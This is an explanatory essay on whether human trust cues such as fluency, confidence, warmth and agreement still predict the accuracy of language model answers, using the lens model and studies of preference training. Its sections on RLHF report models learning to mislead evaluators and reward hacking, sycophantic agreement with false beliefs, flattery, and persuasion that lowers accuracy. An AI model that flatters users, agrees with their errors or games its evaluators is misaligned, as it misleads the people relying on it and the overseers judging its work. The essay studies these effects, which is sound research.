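# Do human rules of thumb for trust still work on language models?

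## How people judge whom to trust, and when their rules of thumb work

A trust heuristic is a simple rule for deciding whom to believe from one or a few signs. People use such rules because they can seldom check what others tell them. A patient cannot redo the diagnosis, and someone who asks a stranger for directions usually has no map. But people can observe whether a source speaks fluently, sounds sure, gives reasons, stays consistent, seems friendly, and has been right before. Psychologists call these signs cues because people use them to infer something they cannot observe, in this case whether an answer is right.

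Language models are AI systems, trained on large amounts of text, that answer questions in ordinary language. Their answers display most of the same cues. Whether people go wrong by relying on these cues depends on how well each one predicts that a model's answer is right and how much weight people give it. Psychologists had worked out ways to separate these two factors long before language models came into general use.

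### Ecological rationality

One way to assess a rule of thumb is to compare it with logic and probability theory and count every departure as an error. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) describes two views that share this standard and disagree only about whether people meet it. In the classical view, human inference follows the laws of probability. The "heuristics and biases" research of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky collected cases where it does not.

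Gigerenzer and his co-workers judged rules of thumb by a different standard, which they took from Herbert Simon. Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the person's mental capacity as the other. Nobody can explain how scissors cut by looking at only one blade. On this view, which its proponents call ecological rationality, a rule is rational to the extent that it fits the environment where people use it, and finding out whether it fits takes measurement.

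The recognition heuristic, which is to pick whichever of two options you have heard of, can predict well even though it looks poor as logic because it treats ignorance as evidence. *Environments That Make Us Smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2007) reports that the collective name recognition of tennis novices picked the winner in 72% of men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003, against 69% for the experts' ratings. The rule works there because people talk about winning players. It fails where fame has another origin, and people seem to sense this. Few of them infer that Chernobyl is a large city from having heard of it. So people can drop a cue when they know why it misleads, which matters for any attempt to teach them to read language models differently.

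A second rule, Take The Best, is closer to how someone might choose between two advisers. The person goes through the cues in order of how often each one points to the correct option, stops at the first cue on which the two options differ, and ignores the rest. Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested it against five methods that combine all the information, including multiple regression. The task was to say which of two German cities was larger, using pairs drawn from the 83 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Take The Best matched or beat all five methods in speed and accuracy. According to Todd and Gigerenzer, it does best where one cue is much better than the next, and less well where all cues are about equally useful. Because no combination of other cues can outweigh the best one, the judgment fails if that cue stops working.

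Some psychologists still hold to the classical standard. *Fast, frugal, and rational* (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, 2003) defends a role for rational norms in explaining behaviour. The two camps disagree about whether people should combine everything they know, but this matters less for trust than one might expect. Probability theory also gives a cue weight only to the extent that it is associated with right answers, so both camps would ignore a cue that predicts nothing.

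Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development use the term "social rationality" when the environment consists of other people. Trust heuristics fall under this term, and they developed in an environment where every speaker was human.

### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the standard account of how cues work. A person wants to know a hidden property and judges it from the observable traces it leaves, which are the cues. Brunswik compared the cues to a lens because the person sees the hidden property only through them.

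*Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) illustrates the principle with a tourist in Manhattan who keeps guessing the heights of skyscrapers. The true height is hidden, so the tourist relies on cues such as the number of floors and the height of nearby buildings. A cue's ecological validity is how closely it correlates with the true height, and its utilisation is how much weight the tourist gives it. The guesses are accurate when the cues that most influence the tourist are also the ones that best predict height. For someone reading a language model's answer, the hidden property is whether the answer is right, a cue might be a confident tone, and the judgment is how far to believe the answer.

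Low accuracy alone does not show why a judgment failed. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) includes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides. The ratings had a correlation of −0.001 with how many months the patients survived. The slides may have held no information about survival, or the pathologists may have attended to the wrong features, and each problem would need a different remedy.

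The lens model equation separates these possibilities. It describes the hidden property Yₑ and the judgment Yₛ as two weighted sums of the same cues X₁ to Xₖ, each with a remainder ε that the cues do not account for:

Yₑ = βₑ₁X₁ + … + βₑₖXₖ + εₑ

Yₛ = βₛ₁X₁ + … + βₛₖXₖ + εₛ

The weights βₑ belong to the environment and the weights βₛ to the person. Regression chooses the weights so that neither remainder correlates with the cues. The correlation between property and judgment therefore has just two sources, the agreement between the two weighted sums and the agreement between the two remainders:

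rₐ = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

- rₐ is achievement, the correlation between the person's judgments and the truth.
- Rₑ is predictability: how well the cues, given the best possible weights, predict the hidden property.
- Rₛ is consistency: how well the cues predict the person's own judgments, which is high for someone who applies the same rule every time.
- G is matching, the correlation between what the environment's weights predict and what the person's weights predict.
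- C is the correlation between the two remainders. It picks up cues the researcher left out and any use of cues that a weighted sum cannot express.

When C is zero, accuracy is the product of matching, consistency and predictability, so a low value for any one of them lowers accuracy. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered these statistics for 259 judgment tasks from five decades of research. On average, matching was 0.81, consistency 0.80, predictability 0.79, C 0.05 and accuracy 0.55. People judged fairly well, and the outcomes were fairly predictable.

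If the same people apply the same habits in a setting where the cues predict very little, and Rₑ drops from 0.79 to 0.20, their accuracy falls from about 0.51 to 0.13, leaving C aside. They may not notice the drop. Across the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, predictability had almost no correlation with matching (−0.01) or consistency (0.08). People applied their rules about as steadily in noisy settings as in orderly ones, so feeling practised and consistent is no evidence that the cues work.

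G also falls when a new setting leaves some cues informative but people watch others. The experiments that Scholten and colleagues review indicate that people who know little about an environment first rely on the cues that stand out, and move towards the valid ones with experience. But participants in such experiments typically learn the right answer after every guess, while someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule may never find out whether its answer was right.

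The same review casts some doubt on whether people actually use Take The Best. In one set of experiments by Arndt Bröder, more than half of the participants followed it only when looking up a cue cost something, the cues came one at a time and feedback followed. Otherwise, most people weighed and added cues. People therefore probably judge a source by combining several impressions more often than by relying on one, and several weak cues that fail together could do as much harm as one strong cue that fails.

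### Measuring how good a cue is

Calling a cue "valid" can mean several things, which give different numbers. Suppose a source gives 100 answers, 50 of them right, and a cue such as a confident tone accompanies 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Cue absent | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The most natural measure is the chance that an answer with the cue is right, which here is 40 out of 60, or 67%. This figure means little until it is compared with the base rate, the share of all answers that are right, which is 50%. Among answers without the cue, 10 out of 40 are right, or 25%.

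Lens model studies use correlation instead. For a table like this, the correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means the cue is unrelated to being right. In this example, it is about 0.41.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein define a cue's validity for choices between two options. Among the cases where the cue favours one option over the other, validity is the share in which it favours the correct one, or R/(R+W), where R is the number of right inferences and W the number of wrong ones. If a person must pick between one right and one wrong answer drawn from the table, there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 possible pairs. Only the right answer has the cue in 40 × 30 = 1,200 of them, and only the wrong answer has it in 20 × 10 = 200. Validity is therefore 1,200/1,400, or 86%. This is well above 67% because a comparison also uses the absence of the cue from the other answer.

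In the remaining 1,100 pairs, both answers have the cue or neither does, so the person can only guess. The share of pairs in which a cue separates the options is its discrimination rate, here 56%. A cue can score very well on one measure and very poorly on the other. Among the German cities, the national capital always had the larger population, but this cue separated only 2% of pairs. Having a football team in the top league was right in 87% of the pairs it separated, and it separated 30%. A cue that accompanies every answer has a discrimination rate of zero, so if all of a model's answers read smoothly, smoothness cannot help anyone choose among them.

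The likelihood ratio is how often the cue accompanies right answers divided by how often it accompanies wrong ones. In the example, that is 40/50 divided by 20/50, or 2. Multiplying the odds that an answer is right by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the cue. Here the odds start at 1 to 1 and become 2 to 1, which is the 67% from before. A cue with a ratio of 1 carries no information because it leaves the odds unchanged.

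This measure is useful for language models because it separates the cue from the base rate. If a source is right 90% of the time and its confident tone has a ratio of 1, its confident and unconfident answers will be right equally often. A user who sees that nine out of ten confident answers are right could easily credit the tone. If the ratio were 2, the odds that a confident answer is right would double from 9:1 to 18:1, raising the probability from 90% to about 95%. A high success rate among answers that show a cue is therefore poor evidence for the cue. One also has to count how many of the wrong answers show it.

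### Why cues stay valid among people

A cue predicts a hidden property only when some process keeps the two linked. For trust in people, there seem to be three such processes.

The simplest reason a rule of thumb works is that the cue and the quality it signals have a common cause. Someone who has repaired boilers for twenty years can talk about them fluently and diagnose their faults, because experience produced both abilities. The fluency does not cause the correct diagnosis, so a course in public speaking would improve only the fluency. The recognition heuristic also depends on a common cause, since success on the court produces both a player's fame and the next win. The heuristic can mislead people about the size of Chernobyl, which is famous for an unrelated reason.

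A cue can also be reliable because it is hard to fake. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the example of male toads, which judge a rival's size by the pitch of its croak before deciding whether to fight. A small toad can rarely produce a deep croak. Among people, a long, orderly answer with accurate references is far harder for a bluffer to produce than for an expert. This difference matters because a cue that was equally hard for everyone to produce would not help distinguish the knowledgeable from the ignorant.

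Some cues, such as saying "I'm certain," take no effort to give. They can still be informative if misusing them brings a penalty later. For example, people stop asking a colleague who has been certain and wrong three times. This works only if listeners learn of the error and remember who made it, and if the speaker minds the penalty. Even then, it doesn't always prevent deception. Volkswagen had a great deal of reputation to lose, yet *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) gives the fraudulent data in the company's emissions scandal as an example of deliberately deceptive cues.

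### How training shapes a language model's answers

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model receives passages of text and assigns probabilities to the next word or fragment of a word. After each attempt, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly to make the text that actually came next more probable. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar and style. It also learns a good deal of factual knowledge, because knowing some chemistry, for example, makes text about chemistry easier to predict.

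Developers then train the model on example conversations, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing a text. In preference training, which usually comes next, human raters compare answers, a second model often learns to predict their verdicts, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that score well. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, call this the dominant approach to alignment and note that it often uses the pooled preferences of many people. Developers also train many recent models on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the result and reward correct solutions.

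This history gives reason to doubt each of the three supports, though not to write any of them off in advance.

A person learns to sound like an expert while becoming one, but pretraining can give a model the style without all the knowledge. A model may learn how a cardiologist writes from thousands of pages, lack the one fact needed to answer a question, and still be able to answer in the same fluent style. Style and knowledge may still partly share a cause, since a model's wording could well become more hesitant or more variable on topics with little training text. Whether it does has to be tested for each cue.

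The effort behind a statement is a less promising guide to whether to trust a model. A model uses roughly the same computation to produce a word whether the word is true or false, so inventing a reference takes about as much computation as giving a real one. Lengthy reasoning uses more computation, but a wrong answer can take as much as a right one.

When a user catches a language model in an error, its parameters do not change, and the next user gets the same model. The company that makes the model still has a reputation to protect and can train against false confidence, so some indirect pressure remains. Preference training may have the opposite effect if raters reward a confident or agreeable manner for its own sake. Automatic checks on mathematics and code penalise wrong results, but a check of only the final result does not assess the answer's tone.

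### The Trustworthiness Assessment Model

Schlicker and colleagues applied the lens model to AI systems in their Trustworthiness Assessment Model. People use cues to judge a hidden property, the system's actual trustworthiness, and their judgment is its perceived trustworthiness. Drawing on David Funder's work on how people judge one another's personalities, the researchers list four conditions for an accurate assessment, two concerning the system and two concerning the person.

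Relevance means that the cue is associated with actual trustworthiness. Results on the task in question are relevant, and a brand's popularity is much less so. Availability means that the person can access the cue. The quality of the training data may be highly relevant, but users rarely have access to it. An available cue may still go undetected, for instance when the information is behind a link that few people notice. Utilisation means interpreting the cue correctly and giving it the right weight. Schlicker and colleagues point to research in which lay people gave more weight to a handful of their own experiences with a system than to large-scale testing, and to a first-error effect, in which an early mistake weighs more heavily than a later one.

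The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment, so its model is more useful for locating faults than as a finding. The model adds to Brunswik's account by including relevant cues that nobody can see, which drop out of the lens model equation. Including them suggests a remedy, which is to publish them.

A system's actual trustworthiness also depends on who is relying on it. In one of the paper's examples, a novice might reasonably rely on a diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time while an expert requires 95%, because each compares the system with what they could do alone. In another, a system recognises melanoma with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin, so it meets a 90% standard for a patient with light skin but not for one with dark skin.

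Users get many cues second-hand, from a certificate, a product manual or a satisfied colleague. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues. They save effort, but they reflect the standards and mistakes of whoever made the assessment. They also tend to describe the system as a whole. A user who knows that a system errs in 5% of cases still has to decide whether the answer on the screen is wrong, and a certificate doesn't help with that because it applies equally to every answer. People therefore need some cues for deciding how much to rely on a model in general, and others for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

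Schlicker and colleagues divide trust in a person into three parts, following research on trust within organisations. These are trust in the person's ability, or competence in some domain; their benevolence, or wish to do the other person good; and their integrity, or adherence to principles the other person accepts. Benevolence and integrity together make up what people usually call good will. Someone can have good will without ability, as when a kind neighbour knows nothing about pensions, or ability without good will, as when a salesman who knows pensions well misleads a customer.

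A person's signs of good will are evidence of accuracy because they suggest that the person will share what they know and admit what they don't. A warm manner adds little if the speaker knows nothing. The connection between good will and accuracy is harder to trace in a language model. Research on automation replaces benevolence with purpose, roughly whether the system has a positive orientation towards the person using it, which depends largely on what its developers built it to do. The tone of an answer is weak evidence of the developers' aims and weaker evidence of the model's competence, yet people respond to it. Schlicker and colleagues note that making an automated system more humanlike can raise trust in it, although a designer could give any system a humanlike manner, whatever it is able to do.

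## How training on human approval affects cues such as warmth and agreement

Preference training rewards a model for answers that people like. This mostly serves users well, since people tend to like correct answers. But raters often can't check an answer fully, so they judge it partly by the same cues other people use, such as warmth and agreement. Training then adds those cues to wrong answers as well as right ones, which makes the cues less useful for telling the two apart.

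### From comparisons to a changed model

The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters pick the better of two answers, and a reward model, which learns to predict their choices, gives each answer a score r. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the gap between two scores sets the chance that raters prefer the first answer to the second:

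P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that raters pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. In the last step, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what an ideal version of this step would do:

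new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how hard the training pushes for reward. The formula implies that training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common and low-scoring kinds less common. Suppose a user's question contains a false belief, the original model agrees with it 30% of the time, and answers that agree score one point higher than answers that correct it. If β is 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, so the trained model agrees 54% of the time. If β is 2, it agrees 76% of the time.

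The same arithmetic applies to a confident tone, or anything else that raters reward. In the earlier table, the cue accompanied 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose that after training it accompanies 98% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. The ratio falls to 98/95, or about 1.03. If half of all answers are right, seeing the cue raised the chance that an answer was right from 50% to 67% before training, but raises it to just under 51% afterward. These figures are invented, but any strong enough reward for a cue will have this effect, because it pushes both shares toward their limit of 100% and the ratio toward 1.

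The absence of the cue would still be some evidence that an answer is wrong, since 5% of wrong answers lack it, compared with 2% of right ones. But only 3.5% of all answers lack it, so readers could rarely use this evidence.

Training on human approval can make a model more accurate while making a cue such as confidence less informative. If raters reward both correct answers and confident ones, the model answers correctly more often (a higher base rate), but its confidence becomes weaker evidence that a given answer is correct (a lower likelihood ratio). A user would then be justified in trusting the model more overall while giving less weight to how confident each answer sounds.

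Whether training increases agreement with false beliefs depends on what the raters prefer. Shapira and colleagues show that when training pushes only weakly for higher reward, such agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. The effect of a stronger push is less predictable, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average. There is some evidence that raters favour agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which human evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps favouring agreement were common and shifted behaviour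 in every configuration they considered.

### A direct test, and a failed replication

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to spot. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote short programs. Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters.

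The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One had learned from human judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The programming model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests available. This imitated the evaluators, who mostly ran a few simple tests of their own.

People then judged the models' answers from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task. The 35 evaluators for the reading task had three minutes per question, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes. The last column of the table covers only questions that both versions of a model got wrong.

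| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while true accuracy hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on reward and behaviour, reports that true accuracy fell by 1.8 points for the reading model trained on Chatbot Arena data. In the task-specific setting, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

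Wen and colleagues found that before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited invented evidence that had little to do with the question. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence more convincing. Incorrect programs also became harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests more often. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause.

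Later work has considerably weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs, which they believe made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly). They corrected the problems in one experiment, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not question the general idea that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

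The argument from the reward formula therefore still holds, but the percentages in the table are weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They may mostly reflect the effects of a badly broken reward.

### Why good will is evidence among people

Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, point out that the interests of speaker and listener rarely match perfectly, so a speaker may say whatever has the desired effect, whether or not it is true. In a standard theory from social psychology, to judge someone's warmth is to judge whether they intend to help or to harm, so a warm adviser is less likely to mislead on purpose.

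Agreement is evidence for a different reason. Suppose two people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. They are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 84% of the time (49 out of 58). So it makes sense to be surer of your answer when a friend has reached it independently. If the friend just repeats your answer, the chance that it is right stays at 70%.

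People know that friends soften hard truths and tell white lies to keep a relationship going, and a listener who knows the friend can allow for it. Praise from a friend who usually speaks plainly is more informative than praise from one who praises everything. To make the same allowance for a language model, a user would need to know how often it agrees with people who are wrong.

### Training models to be warm

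Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how making a model friendlier affects its accuracy. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 model responses from real conversations to sound warmer, without changing their meaning or factual accuracy. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to produce answers like the rewritten ones.

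The researchers compared the warm and original models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35% across models and tests. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points, a relative increase of about 60%.

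The gap in error rates between the warm and original models depended on what the user wrote. It grew to 11.9 percentage points when the user expressed sadness along with the question, and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In the paper's example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model politely corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

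To test whether any extra training would damage a model, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models scored nearly as well as before on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on one test. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but their error rate was still 7 points higher after adjusting for length. Instructing a model to be warm, without extra training, also increased errors, but by less and not as consistently.

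No raters took part in this training, so the result does not come from a reward for agreement. The researchers suggest two explanations. In human text, warm language may often occur when people avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns one also learns the other. Earlier preference training may also have taught the models to put harmony before correctness, and warmth training may then have strengthened that tendency.

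Whether warmth is a sign of error depends on what the user is comparing. If an original model is wrong 15% of the time and its warm version about 22%, a user who sees equal numbers of answers from both will find warmth in 48% of the right answers and 59% of the wrong ones. This gives warmth a likelihood ratio of about 0.8, so a warm answer is slightly more likely to be wrong than a cold one. But most people use one model at a time, and if all of its answers are equally warm, the tone can't help them decide which to believe. Ibrahim and colleagues compared versions of a model, and did not test whether the warmer answers from a single version were more often wrong.

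Most users can probably learn almost nothing about a particular answer from its warmth. The user's situation is a more useful warning sign, since the warm models did worst when a sad user already held a mistaken view. Such a user may also be especially inclined to take a kind reply as a sign of good advice.

### How users respond to agreement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a broader kind of sycophancy, in which a model approves of what the user has done. The 11 models they tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advice-givers did. For one set of questions, the researchers selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all by posters the community had judged to be at fault. The models sided with these posters in 51% of cases on average.

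The Decoder, a technology news site, reproduces an example in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take theirs home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as justified or unjustified.

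Participants who got the approving replies felt 62% and 43% more "in the right" in the imagined disputes and 25% more in the live conversations. They were also 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They rated the replies 9% to 15% higher in quality.

People used the model's agreement as a cue for trusting it. In the live conversations and one of the imagined-dispute experiments, approval raised ratings of moral trust (such as whether the model was truthful and had good will) by 6% to 9%, and ratings of performance trust (such as whether it was capable and dependable) by 6% to 8%. People who were told they were right therefore thought the model slightly more competent, even though it was instructed to approve whatever they had done. They were also 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

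A friendly, humanlike style had much less influence than the verdict itself. Cheng and colleagues varied the two separately in one experiment and, after correcting for multiple comparisons, found that style had no overall effect on trust or rated quality. This suggests that a user who has learned to discount a chatty tone could still be swayed by a sober reply that takes their side. People trusted a reply less when it was labelled as AI-written, but its approval changed their view of the dispute just as much. Participants often described the approving models as "objective" or "honest".

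These experiments measure how people use the cue better than they measure how valid it is. A personal dispute has no certain right answer, and the experiments compared approval with disapproval but included no neutral reply. People might well rate any adviser lower after being told off. Flattery also matters on questions that do have right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that flattery was the strategy most associated with successfully persuading people.

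### Training and prompting for persuasion

Developers might optimise a model for things other than approval, such as changes in belief. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The researchers measured how far opinions moved and checked the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims, using a model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

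One of their methods closely resembles preference training. They trained a reward model to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. At each turn, they generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score. With open-source models, this added 2.3 percentage points to the average change in opinion and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

Other changes reduced accuracy more. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, and moved opinions 27% more than simply telling it to be persuasive. But only 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. OpenAI's later training of GPT-4o showed a similar pattern. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

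False claims did not appear to persuade better than true ones. A model told to use fabricated information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims had no positive link with persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so the models seem to have persuaded people by making more claims, and to have made more mistakes as they did so. Not every kind of training reduced accuracy. Training open-source models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and had no significant effect on persuasion.

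Still, the experiments show that a cue can become less reliable when a model is instructed to produce it. A person who can give 25 relevant facts in a nine-minute conversation probably knows the subject. GPT-4o gave that many when told to, and more than a third of its claims were inaccurate. Ordinary assistants aren't told to change people's politics, so these accuracy figures don't carry over to everyday questions. Even in these experiments, 81% of all claims were accurate.

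### Do the findings hold for current models?

All of these tests of models' own behaviour used systems from 2025 or earlier. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models from 2024. Cheng and colleagues report in their preprint (2025) that they ran their tests between March and August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was one of the newest models they tested. Companies have released much stronger models since then, so the percentages are best read as results for older models. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is uncertain how the trade-off will appear in deployed systems, whose training may be more sophisticated than theirs.

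There are good reasons to expect training to improve accuracy on factual questions. Raters' judgments follow the truth to some extent. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, human judgments correlated with actual correctness at 0.49, so a model trained on them gets some reward for being right. Where a program checks the result, as it often can in mathematics and coding, agreeing with a user's mistake earns no reward.

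Better knowledge should also help directly. The formula from Shapira and colleagues implies that training adds little agreement with a false belief when the original model almost never agrees with it. If the model agrees 1% of the time, the same one-point bonus that raised agreement from 30% to 54% raises it only to about 2.7%. However, several earlier studies they cite found that larger models were more sycophantic. All of this helps less with personal advice, because no program can check who was at fault in a quarrel and the user's satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure.

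Developers have also acted against the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became excessively flattering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes the model encouraging a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". Shapira and colleagues mention reports that attribute such failures to giving short-term preference signals too much weight. The withdrawal shows that concern for its reputation can give a company some reason to limit flattery, although in this case it took a conspicuous failure. The public would find it much harder to notice a model that agrees slightly too often.

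Shapira and colleagues propose a more systematic remedy, subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. They derive the smallest correction that stops training from making the model more sycophantic than it was originally. In the example above, a penalty of one point would cancel the bonus and bring agreement with the false belief back to 30%.

A cruder penalty on all agreement would also make the model confirm fewer true beliefs. Suppose a model agrees with 98% of users' true beliefs and 95% of their false ones, and a penalty divides the odds of agreement by 20 for both. It would then agree with 71% of the true beliefs and 49% of the false ones. The likelihood ratio of its agreement would rise from 1.03 to about 1.46, so agreement would be better evidence that a belief is true, but the model would fail to confirm 29% of true beliefs. To avoid that, the reward has to depend on whether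 the belief is true, which is hardest to judge on questions where the raters don't know the answer either.

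## Fluent and polished writing

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easily a reader takes something in. This depends on the reader as well as the text, so a sentence about cricket is easier for someone who follows cricket. In everyday speech, fluent writing means good writing. Good prose is usually easy to read, so people tend to confuse the two meanings. But ease and quality are signs of truth for different reasons, and language models affect those reasons differently.

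### Ease of reading

People tend to believe what they find easy to take in. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews the experiments. In a 1977 study by Hasher and colleagues, participants heard forty statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false, and rated how likely each was to be true. In a second session, they heard twenty of those statements again, along with twenty new ones, and rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true.

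Memory explains part of the effect of repetition, since people may treat remembering a claim as evidence that it is true. But repetition also makes statements more believable to people who don't recognise them. Begg and colleagues (1992) presented half of their statements as coming from a man and half from a woman, and told participants that one of the two was always wrong. Participants later judged the statements labelled false to be true more often than new statements.

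Reber and Schwarz (1999) found a similar effect without repetition. Their participants read statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" and judged more of them true when the letters stood out strongly from the background than when the contrast was moderate, though contrast has no bearing on whether a statement is true. Other researchers found that aphorisms seem truer when they rhyme. People apparently can't tell where the feeling of ease comes from, so anything that makes a statement easier to process can make people more likely to believe it.

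The effect is especially strong when a statement is unexpectedly easy to read, for instance when it follows several that are only moderately readable. Smooth prose might therefore persuade less in a long conversation with a chatbot, where everything is smooth, than on a web page where it stands out. This is a guess, since the experiments did not involve chatbots.

### Is ease a valid cue?

Reber and Unkelbach argue that people are justified in using ease as a cue to truth, provided that most of the statements they meet are true. They start from Bayes' theorem:

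P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) · P(true) / [P(easy | true) · P(true) + P(easy | false) · P(false)]

Here P(true) is the share of true statements among those a person has come across before. The argument's next assumption is that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process. P(easy | true) and P(easy | false) are then equal and cancel, which leaves P(true | easy) = P(true). So if more than half of the statements a person has come across are true, more than half of the easy ones are true. Reber and Unkelbach count a cue as reliable when it does better than the 50% expected from guessing, so ease is a reliable cue under these conditions.

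But under that assumption ease has a likelihood ratio of 1, so how often someone is right when they believe easy statements depends only on the base rate of true statements. Someone who believed every familiar statement, easy or not, would be right just as often.

A reviewer of the paper gave an example of the reverse case, in which an excellent cue fails the 50% test. Suppose that only one in a thousand possible statements is true, and that a true statement has a 1 in 3 chance of being easy, while a false one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Ease then has a likelihood ratio of about 333, but only a quarter of the easy statements are true. Reber and Unkelbach answer that people need to judge only the statements they meet. That is fair, but the test still measures mostly how common true statements are in a person's surroundings.

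Reber and Unkelbach also give reasons to think that true statements feel easy to process more often than false ones do. The Great Pyramid has one true height and any number of false ones, so people will probably hear the true figure more often than any particular wrong figure, unless one error has become established. True statements also fit together, and experiments with groups of words suggest that people process coherent material more easily. To use invented numbers, suppose that 90% of statements are true, and that true statements feel easy 60% of the time and false ones 40%. The ratio would then be 1.5, and ease would raise the probability that a statement is true from 90% to about 93%. Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that there is little research on how closely ease and truth go together outside the laboratory. Their evidence that most statements are true includes a comparison of cancer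 information on Wikipedia and on a professionally maintained site, which found errors in fewer than 2% of cases on both.

The evidence is better for related judgments about quantities. Hertwig and colleagues (2008) found that fluency influences people's estimates of city populations. People hear more about large cities than small ones, so how readily a city comes to mind is a clue to its size.

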